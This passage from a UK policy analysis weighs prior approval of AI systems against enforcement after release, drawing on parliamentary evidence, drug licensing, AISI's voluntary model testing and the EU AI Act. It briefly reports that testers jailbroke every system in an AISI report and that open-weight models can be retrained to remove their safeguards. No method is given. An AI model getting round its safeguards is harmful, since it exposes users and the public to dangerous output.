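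This remit would cover a great many spreadsheets, so the regulator would need the risk tiers to keep its work manageable. It would also overlap more with the ICO, but it fits the committee's evidence better than a remit based on technique. If Parliament prefers a narrow definition, it should expect cases like HMRC's to remain with the ICO, the courts and the tribunals, and fund the ICO accordingly.

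### How common such harm is

Five prominent cases cannot show how often AI harms people in the UK. They reached the committee because someone noticed them, and some kinds of harm are much easier to notice than others. Three of the five involve public bodies, which have to answer freedom of information requests, unlike private employers. None of the five concerns recruitment software. Such software may rarely discriminate, or rejected applicants may seldom find out when it does.

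In one private case that did surface, an Uber Eats driver could not log on for work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. Stephenson said the software was worse at recognising Black faces, and that the driver could not have afforded to go to court without the EHRC's support. Existing law gave him a claim, but pursuing one can depend heavily on luck, and a driver without that support might have lost the work.

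The figures also measure different things, so nobody can combine them into an estimate for AI in general. HMRC's 63% is an error rate among real claimants, but it covers a single set of checks. The police figure of 9.9% comes from a laboratory test. The DWP's 200,000 is a count of people, which is little guide to accuracy without the number the algorithm flagged correctly. The evidence on Grok and chatbots included no rate.

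A lack of reported harm is equally hard to interpret. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the police database, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned by mistake. Forces ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024. If one search in 10,000 led officers to question the wrong person, that would be about 50 people. At one in 100, it would be about 5,000. A campaigner quoted by Bot Mutiny said police were not logging their use of the technology, so it may not be possible to tell from their records which figure is closer.

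Cases of harm also don't show how often a system helps. The Home Office credits a six-month trial of fixed live cameras in Croydon with 173 arrests, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap. It also says crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, but without a comparison area nobody can tell how much of that was due to the cameras.

A random audit would give a much better estimate. An auditor could pick 500 police searches and count how many led to an arrest, a wasted visit or nothing. The regulator proposed by the committee could run similar audits across many sectors if Parliament gave it access to the records. The ICO, which already audits police forces, could start with facial recognition now.

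## Approval before release or enforcement afterwards

None of the organisations in those five cases needed a regulator's permission before using its system. The committee would require permission for high-risk systems, and of all the powers it proposes, this is the furthest from what ministers want.

### What regulators can stop today

Neither the EHRC nor the ICO can refuse a new AI product, as both told the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026. Andrew Breeze, appearing for Ofcom, did not say whether it could, but the Online Safety Act gives Ofcom no power to approve products either. Three weeks later, Kanishka Narayan defended checking products after release, telling the committee that the UK treats other technologies the same way.

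Baroness Chakrabarti replied that none of the regulators could say of a new product, "This product should not be used". She was right about products that have not yet gone on sale, but regulators can stop some uses later. In February 2024, for example, the ICO ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to check when staff came to work. By then the company and its partner trusts had collected this data from more than 2,000 employees at 38 leisure centres.

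The choice between approval before release and enforcement afterwards matters most when the regulator does nothing. Under prior approval, a product stays off the market until its developer has shown that it is safe enough, whereas enforcement after release leaves it on the market until the regulator has evidence against it.

How much harm prior approval would prevent depends partly on how quickly regulators would otherwise find faults after release. Suppose developers launch 100 recruitment products in a year, and ten of them each reject 500 people unfairly every month. If regulators take two years to notice, those ten products will have unfairly rejected 120,000 people. An approval process that caught eight of the ten would prevent 96,000 of those rejections. If each approval took four months, the process would also delay the 90 sound products by a combined 360 months.

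If regulators could instead find a biased product within three months of its launch, the ten biased products would harm 15,000 people. Prior approval would then spare only 12,000 of them, while causing the same delay. Better disclosure and regular audits would therefore weaken the case for approving recruitment software in advance, but they would weaken it much less for a system that could cause a disaster in its first week.

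### How the UK approves a medicine

Narayan rejected Chakrabarti's comparison between AI and medicines. He described AI as a general-purpose way of analysing large volumes of data and said it was "much more similar to, say, the internet".

Narayan's comparison with the internet helps explain why ministers prefer to regulate AI by its uses, but it is a poor argument against testing models before release. No regulator could have examined the internet in advance, because nobody launched it as a finished product. A foundation model is a named product that one company launches on a particular date, so a regulator could examine it first. Narayan went on to say that AISI assesses such models before release.

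The comparison with medicines needs a closer look because drug approval involves several steps, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees in the UK. After laboratory work, a company needs the agency's permission to test a drug on people. It usually starts with a few dozen volunteers to look for harmful effects, then tries different doses on a few hundred patients. Finally, it compares the drug with an existing treatment or a dummy pill in a larger group. Patients normally receive one or the other at random, so any large difference in health between the two groups is probably due to the drug.

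The company then applies for a licence for a named condition, dose and group of patients. The MHRA examines the trial results and how the company makes the drug, and decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks for those patients. Its standard timetable is 150 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers.

The checks continue after approval because trials miss rare side effects. If 3,000 people take a drug in a trial, there is only about a one in four chance that any of them will suffer a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. The company must keep collecting safety reports, and doctors and patients can also report problems directly to the MHRA. The agency can suspend or withdraw the licence. The company also needs approval for major changes to the drug, but only has to notify the agency of some minor ones.

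### Approving a hiring tool

The Joint Committee on Human Rights divides AI systems into those that perform one task and those built on foundation models. Most of the steps for approving a drug would work reasonably well for a task-specific system, such as software that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs.

The regulator could easily define the permitted use. It might allow the software to rank warehouse applicants for a recruiter to consider, but not to reject anyone by itself or to rank people for office jobs. An employer that wanted to use it for office jobs would need new evidence, because software that is fair to one group of applicants may be unfair to another.

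Collecting the evidence would be easier than running a drug trial. The developer could test the software on old applications without anyone losing a job, and could run each application twice, changing only the applicant's sex. The developer would still need enough applications to tell bias from chance. If the software shortlists 20% of men but 16% of women, a test would need about 1,450 applications from each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Small groups, such as deaf applicants, would be harder to test because a developer may never have seen that many applications from them.

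A test of this kind measures differences between groups much better than it measures whether the software picks good workers, because the employer doesn't know how the people it rejected would have performed. The MHRA can judge whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but an AI regulator might have reliable evidence only about the risks.

Monitoring after approval would need the biggest changes. Patients often know that they have become ill, and their doctors know what they took. Rejected applicants have no similar way to tell whether the software harmed them, so the regulator would have to make employers report how many people from each group the software shortlisted. These reports would also show the effect of each employer's cut-off. Drug monitoring has less need to track such differences because a drug works in much the same way in every hospital.

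### Approving a foundation model

Regulators approve a drug for defined uses, but a foundation model has no defined use. People use the same model to write poems, check contracts and plan chemistry experiments, and its developer cannot run a trial for each use. A licence for all of them would therefore cover uses that had not been tested.

A regulator could still test the model for a short list of dangers, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Electrical safety tests similarly check an appliance for the risk of shocks and fires, whatever the buyer plans to do with it. A model that passed would not be fit for every purpose, so a company that built recruitment software on it would still need approval for that product.

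Even a short list of tests would require the regulator to define a pass. Dame Chi Onwurah reminded Narayan that in an AISI report of December 2025, testers had "jailbroken" every system they tried, getting past the safeguards against dangerous answers. If the law had required safeguards that nobody could break, none of those systems would have passed. The regulator would have to decide how much skill and time an attacker should need, and raise that standard as attackers improved. It could also never be sure that a model that passed had no faults, because testers can try only a tiny share of the questions users will ask.

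Frequent updates make approval harder still. If a developer releases a new version every three months, a 150-day assessment will end after the next version has replaced the one being assessed. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, has proposed licences for developers who build applications on approved models, with automatic approval for applications that do not significantly improve capability.

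That would spare the regulator a lot of work, but capability is the wrong test for some harms. An update can make a model more biased or easier to jailbreak without making it more capable. The MHRA's way of handling changes is a better guide. The regulator and the developer could agree beforehand which changes need fresh approval. Retraining the model would need it, but correcting a spelling mistake in the chatbot's instructions would not. They could also agree which tests the developer must repeat after every update.

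Parliament could also require notice instead of approval. A developer would send the regulator its test results and could release the model if the regulator did not object within a set period, perhaps 30 days. This would limit the delay, but a regulator with too few engineers might let a dangerous model through because it had not finished reviewing the results in time.

### Whether AISI can rely on goodwill

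AISI already tests some foundation models before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. In an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government said that AISI had tested more than 30 models and that the findings had led companies to change models before release. In May 2026 the government told Parliament that AISI had worked with all the frontier companies before they released their models, according to Westminster Brief.

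Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February that AISI's access to models before release was "unparalleled globally". He had seen no reason to change its institutional design to improve that access, though he would keep the question under review. Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI* describes an earlier government promise to strengthen the institute's role by putting it on a statutory footing. But when a member of the Lords asked in October 2025 whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied by describing its research (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

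Seven months after Narayan's evidence, AISI lost some of the access he had praised. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Reports followed within days that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior US official who said this was the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies", and reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. According to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners saw the models.

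The Trump administration then allowed developers to give AISI early access again, according to a Telegraph story of 11 October summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days. They generally admire AISI's work, but conclude that AISI can no longer take its access for granted and that only legislation could give it a right to see a model.

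A British law could have kept the new models off the UK market until AISI had seen them. Under the voluntary arrangement, the companies were free to launch first. But the law would not have solved the whole problem, because Parliament has power over companies that sell in the UK and not over the White House. Constantin (2026) had reported in July, in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, that the American government was already deciding which companies could use new frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to choose between defying their own government and launching late in Britain.

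Early access to a dangerous model is of limited use if nobody can stop its release. AISI lacks that power, and Narayan's evidence about access also does not address this gap, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to close.

Medicines regulation in the UK also went through a voluntary stage. Thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness and other complaints, injured thousands of babies worldwide before companies withdrew it in the early 1960s. The UK responded with a Committee on Safety of Drugs, which began work in 1964 without legal powers. Drug companies agreed not to sell a new medicine against its advice, and Parliament made licences compulsory in the Medicines Act 1968. As ministers describe AISI's arrangements, AI developers let it test their models but, unlike the drug companies, do not promise to follow its advice.

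### What the EU checks before sale

The EU's AI Act, which the committee suggested as a starting point for due diligence, treats two groups of systems as high-risk. One is AI in products that already need an outside safety check under EU law, such as lifts and many medical devices. An independent testing organisation, known as a notified body, checks the AI with the rest of the product before it goes on sale. The other is a list of uses in eight areas:

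- biometrics;
- critical infrastructure;
- education;
- employment;
- essential services, including benefits and credit;
- law enforcement;
- migration and border control;
- courts and elections.

Developers assess their own systems in seven of these eight areas. In the eighth, biometrics, a developer needs an outside check unless it fully follows official technical standards.

Self-assessment still involves substantial work. The developer of recruitment software has to check its training data for bias, plan how people will oversee the system, and write technical documents explaining how it works. It then declares that the product complies and registers it in an EU database. Regulators can ask for the documents later and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. But nobody outside the company has to read the documents before employers start using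 the software. If the developer tested only for differences between men and women, a regulator might not discover that it had ignored disabled applicants until some of them had missed out on jobs.

Nobody knows how well this works, because the duties have not started. Those for the eight areas were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in other regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. This gave developers of recruitment software another 16 months to comply.

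Opponents of a British Act may take the delay as a warning, and their concern about timing is reasonable. The European Commission asked for more time partly because the technical standards were not ready, so developers did not know exactly what they had to show. This would be a bigger problem for the committee's regulator, because a developer can make a reasonable attempt at assessing itself without official standards, but a regulator cannot fairly approve or refuse a product until it has decided what the product must do to pass. Parliament would have to give the regulator time to write its tests before making approval compulsory.

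The delay is weaker evidence of whether the checks would be worth their cost. It also does not affect foundation models, which the EU regulates separately and without prior approval. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful new models have had to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The EU has therefore combined compulsory testing before release with enforcement afterwards, an option that Chakrabarti and Narayan largely left out of their argument.

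### Developers abroad and open-weight models

In December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, said that developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release. Like Chakrabarti, she compared this with the testing of medicines, and also with aviation. She contrasted AISI's budget of £80 million a year with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion, which is more than 25,000 times as much.

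The next day Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests. He argued that if Britain acted alone, it could lose access to foreign models, including those it needs to defend itself against AI risks. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports both speakers' remarks.

Reynolds's fear is reasonable. In 2024 Meta kept some models that could interpret images out of the EU because of uncertainty about European rules, and Britain is a smaller market. But a company is more likely to leave over a slow or unclear requirement than over a month of tests with an institute it already works with. Ministers also seem willing to accept some of the risk, since they have proposed a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. They could choose when to use that power, though, whereas compulsory testing would apply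 to every model the law covered.

The argument is even weaker for most of the systems the committee is concerned about. If an American supplier of recruitment software left the UK rather than seek approval, employers could buy from a competitor or read the applications themselves. This would be somewhat less convenient for employers but would not harm national security.

Enforcing the law after release is no easier when the company is abroad. In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI, an American company that had collected billions of pictures of faces from the internet, more than £7.5 million. A tribunal overturned the fine the following year because it thought the ICO lacked jurisdiction. A higher tribunal disagreed, but not until October 2025. Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that small, risky services were harder to deal with than big technology companies, many of which have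 large offices in Britain and want to keep their customers here. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000, and 4chan's lawyer said it would not pay.

Prior approval has an advantage with foreign companies, because they have to come to the regulator before they can sell to British customers. If the regulator can tell British employers not to buy an unapproved product, it does not need to collect a fine in California. The EU makes this easier by requiring foreign developers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the EU, and Parliament could require one in the UK.

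Neither approval before release nor enforcement afterwards works well on a developer with no customers in Britain. A Chinese company can publish an open-weight model that anyone in Britain can download. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers are producing more such models, and expects their low cost to speed their spread. Metreweli wanted independent testing to cover open-weight models too, but a British regulator would have little influence over whether the tests took place.

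Approving the original model would not be enough, because someone with the files can retrain it and, with some effort, remove its safeguards. Tests on the published version would be weak evidence of how the altered one behaves.

The regulator could still check what British organisations build with these models. If a London company made recruitment software from a Chinese open-weight model, the regulator could test the finished product and refuse to approve it, whether or not the Chinese developer co-operated. But this would not stop criminals from using the same model to plan a cyberattack, because they would not apply for approval.
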